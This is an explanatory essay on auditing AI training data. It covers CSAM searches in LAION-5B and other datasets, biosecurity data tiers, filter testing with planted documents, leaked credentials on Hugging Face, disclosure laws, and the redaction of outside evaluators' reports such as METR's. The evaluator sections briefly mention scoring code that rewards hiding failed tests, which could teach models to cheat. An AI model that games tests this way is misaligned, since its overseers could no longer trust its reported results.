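At any sensible threshold, matching against a list of known images will miss a new image that resembles none of them. British border officers can scan a phone for known abuse images in about 15 seconds, but the scan would miss newly made images on a phone with no known ones, according to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. AI classifiers can search for new images by estimating how likely each image is to show abuse, but someone with legal authority then has to confirm the results.

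### The LAION-5B audit

The best-known audit of this kind is *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023), from the Stanford Internet Observatory. It examined LAION-5B, a public dataset of links to 5.8 billion web images and their captions. Developers had used parts of it to train the Stable Diffusion image generators.

PhotoDNA's online service accepted about five links a second by default, so checking the whole dataset would have taken about 37 years. Thiel explained how he narrowed the search in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*:

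1. He selected links that the dataset's own labels rated most likely to be explicit and sent them to PhotoDNA. The service fetched the images itself, so his team didn't have to download them.
2. He passed the matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which could lawfully look at the images and weed out false alarms.
3. He used the confirmed images to find similar ones. The dataset came with a numerical description of each image's content, so software could list its nearest neighbours. In one part of the dataset, 27 matches led to 2,773 new candidates, according to MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse*.
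4. To look for new abuse images, he ran a classifier from the nonprofit Thorn on images that PhotoDNA had not flagged, and sent the top results to the Canadian centre.
5. He compared exact fingerprints stored in the dataset with NCMEC's list.

The audit found 3,226 suspected abuse images, and outside bodies confirmed 1,008 of them, according to the technology news site 404 Media. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* says the researchers viewed none of the images. About 30 percent of the links they checked were dead, so developers who had downloaded the images earlier may have collected more abuse images than the audit found. Thiel guessed that the true number was two to five times what he had found.

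The nonprofit that made the dataset, also called LAION, withdrew it in December 2023 and released a cleaned version in August 2024. LAION (2024) compared 16.2 million fingerprints from British and Canadian child-protection groups, and more from Thiel, with fingerprints it had computed earlier to guard against tampering. It removed 2,236 links without opening any of them. LAION calls this an upper limit on links to known abuse images, because many of the links were probably dead. But most of its matches relied on exact fingerprints, so it would have missed resized copies and images nobody had reported.

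Cleaning the dataset did not change the models already trained on it. Thiel called for those models to be withdrawn, and the company Runway took down an older version of Stable Diffusion that month, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*.

### Later finds and a million false alarms

In 2025 the Canadian Centre for Child Protection searched NudeNet, a dataset of more than 700,000 images that researchers use to train nudity detectors. *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reports that the centre found nearly 680 images, about one in 1,000, that it knew or suspected were abusive or harmful material involving minors. More than 120 showed victims whom the centre could identify or already knew of. The centre did not search for new material. The dataset had been available for download since June 2019,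 and more than 250 academic works had cited it, used it or used a classifier trained on it.

Developers also scan their own data. In *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training data* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Star, Google and OpenAI said they had found suspected abuse images in training data and reported them to NCMEC. Meta and Anthropic said they search too, and Anthropic said it had not reported any from its training data. An outsider can't tell from this whether Anthropic's data is cleaner or its search less thorough.

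Amazon sent NCMEC 1,098,047 reports in 2025 about images and videos it had collected from the web and removed before training. NCMEC's form has a single checkbox for generative AI. When the *New York Times* published figures for the first half of the year, which included about 380,000 reports from Amazon, readers thought the reports were about AI-generated images. A press release for a Senate bill repeated the mistake, according to Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*.

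In January 2026 Amazon told Bloomberg that none of the material was AI-generated and that its software had matched it to known abuse images. This was also misleading, because Amazon had deliberately set a loose threshold. After people reviewed the matches, Amazon confirmed 4,376 and retracted the other 99.60 percent as false alarms.

Amazon says it scanned billions of items. If that means at least two billion, the software flagged fewer than one in 1,800 harmless items. But abuse images were so rare that false alarms still outnumbered them 250 to one. An auditor who reports a count of matches should therefore say how many a person has confirmed.

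Amazon's original reports were also useless to investigators because they did not include the file, its fingerprint or its source. NCMEC therefore could not trace the images or get them removed. Amazon has since supplied web addresses for the confirmed images. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* counts more than 12,000 other reports in 2025 that companies linked to training data.

### Who may look

Most American institutions, including Stanford, are not allowed to view child sexual abuse images even to verify a match, according to the AI Incident Database. Online companies must report suspected images to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). Thiel told Hendrix that nobody was quite sure how the law applied to someone who had a few such images among billions.

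An auditor who copies a training corpus could unknowingly store illegal material and lose access to their accounts. This happened to Mark Russo, an app developer, according to 404 Media's *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data*. Google suspended his accounts after he uploaded the NudeNet dataset to his Google Drive without knowing it contained child sexual abuse material (CSAM). He reported the dataset to a child-safety organisation, which led to its removal, but he couldn't get into his accounts for months.

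In November 2025 the British minister Lord Hanson asked the House of Lords for a legal defence for authorised testers, who could otherwise face prosecution (Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025)). Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June 2026, lets the government create that defence by regulation. The defence would protect only people the government has authorised, and the government could set conditions, charge fees and withdraw the authorisation. According to PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI-generated child abuse material* (2025), ministers also planned an expert group to prevent leaks and look after the testers' wellbeing.

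The defence covers tests of whether a technology can create illegal images or was made to do so, but the Act does not mention datasets. An auditor who examines training images as part of such a test might qualify, since the defence extends to work "in connection with" testing. An auditor who only wants to check that a dataset contains no illegal images probably would not qualify, and would have to leave the images to a body with separate authority to view them.

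The audit of NCMEC's own fingerprint list is a good precedent for auditing a collection that is almost entirely illegal. Reviewers from an outside company, Concentrix, checked the images and videos behind the list. NCMEC trained them and had them work at its secure site in Rochester, New York, but did not direct their decisions. Two reviewers assessed each file separately. The reviewers spent 40 to 65 percent of their working week looking at the material, with regular breaks.

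NCMEC's *Helping child survivors fight to remove sex abuse images* reports that 99.99 percent of 538,922 files were confirmed abuse material, which leaves about 50 that were not. Publishing this result let the public learn how reliable the list was without seeing anything on it.

### Grading biological data by risk

Governments already classify much of their research on nuclear weapons, so an auditor without security clearance can't read it. Biological research is mostly open, and some scientists want to restrict the small part of it that could help an AI model design a dangerous pathogen. A proposal published in *Science* would assign data to Biosecurity Data Levels based on how much it could add to a model's dangerous abilities. Access would be stricter at higher levels.

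A related proposal, NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), applies access tiers to the tools instead of the data. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, would have providers verify who their users are and whether they have a legitimate purpose. In *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, Judd (2026) recommends a single tiered system for the US government's biological data, to replace agencies' differing and incompatible agreements.

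The argument for controlling the data is that developers can't train on data they don't have. Yassif, who works on biosecurity at NTI, is mainly concerned with the very large datasets that laboratories will produce in the coming years. Those are easier to protect than data already on the internet, which nobody can withdraw.

The main objection is that access controls could delay urgent research. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), by a University of Virginia scientist who admires both proposals, examines how the data levels would have worked early in the pandemic. Even the fairly quick British accreditation takes weeks, and laboratories facing a new virus need data on it within days. Accrediting researchers before an outbreak would help, but it could still exclude scientists in countries without such a scheme.

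Yassif raises a second difficulty: whether to restrict only data on human pathogens or a much wider range. A narrow rule might miss data that a model could use as a substitute, while a wide one would burden thousands of biologists who pose no threat. The levels will also be partly guesswork until researchers test how much each type of data adds to a model's abilities.

### Testing a filter without seeing the list

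An auditor may want to confirm that a developer's filter removes dangerous biology. The obvious way is to compare the finished corpus with a list of everything the filter should catch, but the list would be dangerous in itself. The auditor can instead have someone plant test documents:

1. A government body with the right expertise prepares 300 test documents and shows them to neither the auditor nor the developer. They could be harmless stand-ins, like the ones EleutherAI and OpenMined used in their search of a private corpus.
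2. A sealed program mixes the documents into a copy of the unfiltered data.
3. The program runs the developer's filter, after checking that its fingerprint matches the filter used for training.
4. The program counts the test documents that got through, then erases the copy.
5. The auditor receives two numbers: how many documents the program planted and how many got through.

If none of the 300 stand-ins get through, the 3/*n* rule gives 95 percent confidence that the filter misses less than 1 percent of similar documents. If the unfiltered data contained 10,000 dangerous documents, nearly 100 could still remain. The stand-ins may also be easier to catch than real dangerous documents, so the government body should include some that avoid the obvious keywords.

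The same body could also run its own classifier on the finished corpus inside a sealed machine. Two cleared specialists would read a sample of the matches, since many would be false alarms, and the auditor would get only an estimate of the total number of real matches. The developer should not be able to run the classifier freely, because someone could submit one text after another, see which ones it flags, and work out what the government considers most dangerous.

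### Passwords that still work

In June 2026 the security company Truffle Security published the largest known search of AI training data for passwords and access keys. *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets* (Ayrey, 2026) describes a scan of every public dataset on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. The scan covered 187 million files and found 221,303 different credentials that still worked, in 6,003 datasets.

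The scan found 223 access tokens that would let someone change all the code in their owners' projects on the software site GitHub, and 318 that would let someone replace software packages on another site, Docker Hub. Of the 8,594 working database logins, many led to tutorials and hobby projects, but one credential gave access to 393 gigabytes of personal information on about 300 million people, an estimated 3.7 percent of the world's population.

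Ayrey says the company used the credentials only to check that they worked and to measure what they gave access to, for example by asking a database for its size. It read no database rows and downloaded no files. Size alone seems unlikely to show whose information a database holds, and Ayrey left the details of the largest case for a later post. The company told Hugging Face before publishing, withheld the names of the people and organisations affected, and asked more service providers to work with it on cancelling exposed keys.

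An AI auditor should be cautious about testing passwords and keys found in training data, because trying a stranger's password may count as unauthorised access even if the tester reads nothing. The auditor's software could instead send each key to the service that issued it, which can lawfully test the key and cancel it.

Cancelling a key makes every copy useless, however far the copies have spread. Someone pasted one working key into a chatbot, the conversation ended up in a public dataset, and other users copied the dataset about 18 times. Personal records such as medical histories can't be cancelled, only removed, and it makes sense to remove suspected cases as well as confirmed ones. When Human Rights Watch reported 399 links to images that might reveal private details about children, LAION could confirm only some of them but removed all that matched its dataset.

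### When the audit report is a map

A precise report can lead people to the material. Thiel hoped at first to delete the links to abuse images from LAION-5B, then realised that the public record of changes would show exactly which links had been removed. Anyone could have used that record to find the images.

LAION responded by removing about 65 million links at once, nearly all of them to legal images that its filters had rated as suspicious. Only about one in 29,000 of the deleted links was on the list of suspected abuse images. This protects reasonably well against a casual search, but suspected abuse images are still about 90 times as common among the deleted links as in the original dataset.

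Ayrey's post is less careful in one place. It omits the name of the company whose key someone pasted into a chatbot, but it names the dataset and describes the code around the key. A reader could probably find the key quickly, which would be harmless only if the owner had already cancelled it.

Vague reports, like Amazon's, have the opposite problem of giving too little detail to act on. The solution is to write two reports: a public one with counts and error rates, and a confidential one that gives exact locations to the people who can act on them. Two people should handle the confidential report together, so that neither can copy it unnoticed.

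| | Abuse images | Weapons-relevant data | Passwords and personal records |
|---|---|---|---|
| First search | Hash matching, then a classifier for new images | A classifier in a sealed machine | Software that recognises their format |
| Who confirms a match | Two reviewers at an authorised child-protection body | Two cleared specialists | The issuing service for passwords; two vetted reviewers for records |
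| What the public learns | Confirmed images, false alarms and whether the search covered new images | The share of test documents that the filter missed | Totals by type |
| Who gets the locations | NCMEC or its national equivalent | The responsible government body | The issuing service or the dataset's host |
| Remedy | Report and remove | Report and remove | Cancel passwords and remove records |

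The developer also needs the locations so that it can remove the material. LAION complains that it learned of Stanford's findings from the press, one day before publication, although the researchers had known for weeks or months. In an audit, the authorised body should learn of the material first, then the developer, and the public only after the developer has removed it. Before the developer deletes anything, the authorised body should record the files' fingerprints, because deletion would otherwise destroy the evidence that the developer trained on them.

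## Legal powers to inspect and control over publication

Even with a sealed machine and a sound reporting plan, an auditor needs access to the training data and the right to publish what they find. A few laws now require developers to disclose some information about their training data or submit to inspection. Elsewhere, the auditor works under a contract with the developer, which determines how much of the evidence the public can read.

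### Public summaries

The weakest legal demand is for a public description of the data. California's AB 2013, also called the Training Data Transparency Act, has required one since 1 January 2026. It covers generative AI systems offered to Californians since the start of 2022, including free ones. According to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026), developers must cover 12 topics in a "high-level summary" on their websites. The topics include the sources or owners of the datasets, the rough number of data points and the dates of collection. Developers must also state whether they bought or licensed any of the data, and whether the datasets include copyrighted material or personal information.

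AB 2013 has no penalties of its own. Enforcement would likely come through lawsuits under California's Unfair Competition Law, and the state's Department of Justice has asked for money to monitor and enforce AB 2013.

The summaries published so far are brief. OpenAI's summary divides the data for all its systems into public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and says that collection began around 2018. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, also names only broad groups. Orr (2026) objects in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that copyright holders can't learn from OpenAI's summary whether their work is in the data. The law doesn't clearly require developers to disclose this. A developer can truthfully state that its data includes copyrighted material whether it trained on one blog post or a library of pirated novels.

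Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training data. The standard form asks for broad size ranges and the top 10 percent of the internet domains the developer scraped, ranked by the amount of content. A newspaper can look for its website in that list, but a novelist whose book was taken from a pirate library probably can't find the book in the summary. When enforcement began in August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab assessed 39 summaries and counted 20 that were still missing.

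Orr argues that longer lists would not fix the problem, because knowing what is in a dataset doesn't explain why the developer put it there. For example, outsiders don't know how developers' web crawlers select pages, and the selection can favour older, well-linked, English-language sources. This is a good argument about bias, but it is weaker for copyright or leaked test questions, where the auditor needs to know what the dataset contains.

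### xAI's challenge

xAI wants the federal courts to stop California from enforcing AB 2013 against it. It argues that the law compels it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment, and that the wording is too vague. It also argues that forcing it to reveal trade secrets amounts to an unconstitutional taking of its property.

Much depends on how strictly the courts examine the law. xAI wants the strictest test, which would require California to show that the rule serves a compelling interest and is closely fitted to it. California argues that a less demanding test applies because the summaries are factual information about a product. On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. He treated the summaries as probably commercial speech and found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win.

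xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. The court heard arguments on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November. The appeal is only about temporary relief, so the constitutional questions will remain open whoever wins it. Meanwhile the law still applies to xAI.

xAI argues that its trade secrets are at risk because rivals could learn what data to collect from even a partial account of its sources. That is plausible for the name of an unusual supplier, but hard to believe for the categories in the published summaries, since every leading developer is known to use web pages and licensed data. California's lawyers point out that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to publish.

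But the more firmly California insists in its defence that AB 2013 calls only for high-level descriptions, the harder it will be for the state to sue a developer whose description is too high-level to use. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. Confidential inspection would avoid part of this dispute, because a rival can't copy what only a regulator has seen.

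### What the EU AI Office can demand

The AI Act also lets the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, demand more detail than the public summary contains. Under Article 91, it can request the technical documentation that developers of general-purpose models must keep. This documentation must describe where the training data came from, how the developer obtained, selected and filtered it, how many data points it contains, and how the developer checked for unsuitable sources. The Commission can also demand any other information it needs to judge whether the developer has complied with the Act.

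Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself if the documents aren't enough, or to investigate "systemic risks", meaning the large-scale dangers of the most capable models. The Office can appoint independent experts and require access to the model through an API or other technical means, including the source code. A developer that refuses or supplies misleading information faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

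Neither article mentions a right to access the training corpus. The omission looks deliberate, because the same Act gives authorities access to training datasets for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, once the rules for those systems apply. The AI Office could argue that the results of a corpus search are "additional information" it needs. A developer could answer that lawmakers granted access to datasets elsewhere in the Act and chose not to here. The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models only on 2 August 2026, so there has been little time to test either argument.

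The Act helps safety evaluators more than it helps authors. According to one of its explanatory passages, the AI Office should check whether developers have met their copyright duties, but should not assess the training data work by work. So the office may ask how a developer filters out pirated books, but an author who wants to know whether a particular novel was in the training data will probably still have to sue.

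A request under Article 91 could be useful even if the AI Office cannot access the corpus. The Office might ask a developer for the fingerprints of its datasets, its storage logs and the results of an agreed search. The developer would still run the search itself, but it could be fined for giving the Office false fingerprints, logs or results.

### Police inspections in China

China has gone furthest in sending officials into companies. On 6 December 2026 the cybersecurity bureau of the Ministry of Public Security published findings from a year of police inspections of registered AI models and services. The police acted under Order 176, a ministry regulation that lets them check whether companies meet their duties on network, data and information security. *公安部网安局通报 2026 年 AI 大模型监督检查情况* (2026), an account of the notice by the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that more than 60 percent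 of companies had problems with the source, labelling or use of training data.

The bureau's most informative finding was that a leading model developer, which it did not name, had left its suppliers to vet and train the outside workers who labelled its data, and knew nothing about how they did so. The developer therefore could not have described the vetting and training in a public summary, and an auditor would have had to question the suppliers too.

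The bureau also warned that if a company can't show it has carried out a policy, inspectors may treat the policy as evidence of bad management. It wants companies to keep records showing where each dataset came from and what they used it for. The same records would help auditors elsewhere.

It is hard to judge how bad the results are. Faisal (2026), in *China's Police Found Training-Data Problems at Over 60% of the AI Firms*, notes that the bureau did not say how many companies it inspected and announced no penalties. China had 1,245 registered generative AI services and 955 registered applications by the end of October, so 60 percent could mean a few dozen companies or several hundred. "Problems" could also cover anything from a missing form to stolen data. The police could have reached all of the published findings about data through contracts, records and interviews, without searching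 any corpus.

The inspections show that a state can check many developers in one year if the developers have no real choice about cooperating. They are a poor model for publication, because the public gets a percentage without the total it was calculated from and has no way to challenge it. A police force that both inspects companies and investigates crimes is also an awkward choice to hold training data that contains users' conversations.

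### The contract decides

Most outside evaluators of American AI companies have no legal power. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI said they should have "editorial independence". In October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported, citing two anonymous people familiar with the talks, that both companies had privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

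The companies worried that evaluators working inside their offices could take secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators and banning anyone from working inside two companies at once. A person who knew about past evaluations told Reuters that the information a company most wants to protect can be what an evaluator needs to judge the risk. Training data is a clear example, since the scoring code that makes a model better at programming may also teach it to cheat.

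*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both still wanted strict control on 5 October, according to two sources, but that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish. Anthropic reviews reports from firms that are new to its models and has to approve them during an initial period. OpenAI denied wanting approval over entire reports. It usually removes confidential details, and evaluators may tell readers if the cuts were large.

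These replies are compatible with the public promises only if the promises are read narrowly. A company that can approve a report has editorial control over it, even if it intends to give up that right later. New evaluators may also need the money more. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture to place evaluators inside the company, though Anthropic says that pooled or government funding would be better. If the approval rule applies to Accenture, Accenture would have both a financial reason to please Anthropic and less freedom to publish than an evaluator that takes no payment.

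### METR's redacted assessment

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has better terms. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. The company said it can't publish everything relevant to safety, partly because some of it is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". A Ukrainian news report, Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), describes the terms. Anthropic can't veto publication, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customers' data and model architecture. METR may state publicly whether it considers each redaction justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

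Three weeks later METR published its assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took eleven weeks and the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed Anthropic employees about fifteen times, reviewed internal data, and took no payment. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

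Readers of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) can check only part of its reasoning. A notice at the top says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

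The redactions matter mainly because of that warning. Since the hidden evidence doesn't clearly support one conclusion, readers have to trust both that METR reported it honestly and that METR judged it well, on a question where experts who saw everything are still unsure.

The notice also describes broader redaction rights than the October announcement did. According to METR, Anthropic could redact any non-public information in the post, not just a few categories. The work began on 12 August, two months before the announcement, so an older agreement may explain the difference. Before starting, an auditor should get a written list of the categories the company can redact.

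Redaction doesn't always do this much damage. In spring 2026 METR ran a similar exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but according to METR they had no editorial control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, nothing the companies redacted was important to its conclusions. The spring report was about whether AI agents might cause harm inside the companies, while the November assessment was about how fast a company is improving its models, which is much closer to what rivals want to know. An audit of a training corpus would probably resemble the November assessment more.

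There is also evidence that METR can exercise its right to publish unwelcome conclusions. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August. The public version put the speed-up from AI at "not yet" a factor of two. The private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below two but added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private figures and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models were low. But it thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, a statement that a company with full editorial control would have been tempted to cut.

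### How a statistical office differs

Checkers at a statistical office or health data service can also stop a result from leaving, but whether anyone will dislike it should not affect their decision. For example, they should release a table showing that hospital waiting times doubled if every count is large enough, and block a table with a cell that describes two patients even if it flatters the hospital. The researcher can read the rule beforehand, and a second checker should reach the same answer.

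Anthropic's test for withholding a detail is whether it could speed up other developers. No threshold can settle that, and the people best able to judge it work for Anthropic or its rivals. The concern may be sincere, and it isn't only commercial, since someone who fears a race between AI companies would also want to avoid helping the slower ones catch up. But an outsider can't tell whether Anthropic is citing it sincerely.

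A statistical checker removes the details of individuals and leaves the totals, which are the researcher's evidence, whereas Anthropic removed much of the evidence from METR's assessment and left the conclusion.

Six weeks earlier, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) had argued against relying on verdicts of this kind. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, accepts that outsiders must trust evaluators not to lie, but thinks they should not have to trust evaluators' judgement on hard scientific questions. If evaluators publish their evidence, outside scientists can form their own views, and everyone can see which evaluators are good. She also wants AI companies to learn from each other's safety work, and points out that they mostly do this by reading what the others publish.

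Her last argument conflicts with Anthropic's reason for redacting, because both assume that competitors will read the report and copy what they find. Copying is good if the audit describes a filter that removes weapons research from a corpus, but publishing a data mixture that makes models better at writing code mostly helps rivals. A redaction rule for training data should therefore take into account what a competitor would do with a detail, as well as whether it is secret.

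### Settling a disputed redaction

A neutral redactor could read the full report and decide each dispute over what to withhold, as judges do when a company asks them to seal a document. Like a neutral reviewer of an auditor's queries, the redactor would need to recognise trade secrets and would be one more person who could leak them. Redactors would also tend to be too cautious, because the developer would complain at once if they released a real secret, but hardly anyone could tell if they hid useful evidence. As in output checking, disputed passages should therefore be published unless the developer can explain what harm that would cause.

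The redactor could also reject a company's claim that audit information is confidential if the company publishes the same kind of information, such as a benchmark score or a fact about its data, in its own advertising.

Another option is to give regulators the full version. According to the news aggregator PulseAugur, METR has proposed sharing sensitive information about risk with government bodies, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries. A regulator that had read both versions could tell the public whether the redacted one was fair. In Europe, the AI Office might be able to demand the full report under Article 91. METR also acknowledges that developers who have to share bad news may avoid looking for it. An outside auditor reduces that danger by looking for it independently, provided the developer can't limit the auditor's questions. The regulator's copy would still need protection,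 because hackers and litigants might try to obtain it.

A log of redactions would cost much less. METR's table is a start, but a log could also record whether each hidden item made the auditor more or less worried. For an audit of fine-tuning data, it might look like this:

| What the developer removed | Its reason | Effect on the auditor's concern | What the report gives instead |
|---|---|---|---|
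| The supplier of 40 coding tasks | Rivals could hire it | None | "An outside supplier" |
| Scoring code that rewards hiding a failed test | Rivals could copy the rest of the task | Raises it | A one-sentence description of the fault |
| The share of synthetic conversations | Part of the data mixture | Lowers it | "Less than half" |

Each entry in the third column has three possible values, so it reveals at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits. A rival would learn almost nothing from the column, but a reader who saw that nine of ten hidden items had raised the auditor's concern would have reason to doubt a reassuring press release.

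This process only works if the developer has a deadline for objecting. The court protocols for inspecting OpenAI's and Anthropic's data gave each company about a week to object to a request for copies. METR published seven days after its stay at Anthropic ended, although the two sides may have settled some redactions earlier. A week or two seems reasonable for objections to an audit report. When the deadline passed, the auditor would publish the undisputed parts and send the rest to the neutral redactor, who would also have a deadline.

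If the developer doesn't answer in time, the auditor should be free to publish everything except personal details and dangerous instructions, which they should leave out whether or not anyone objects.
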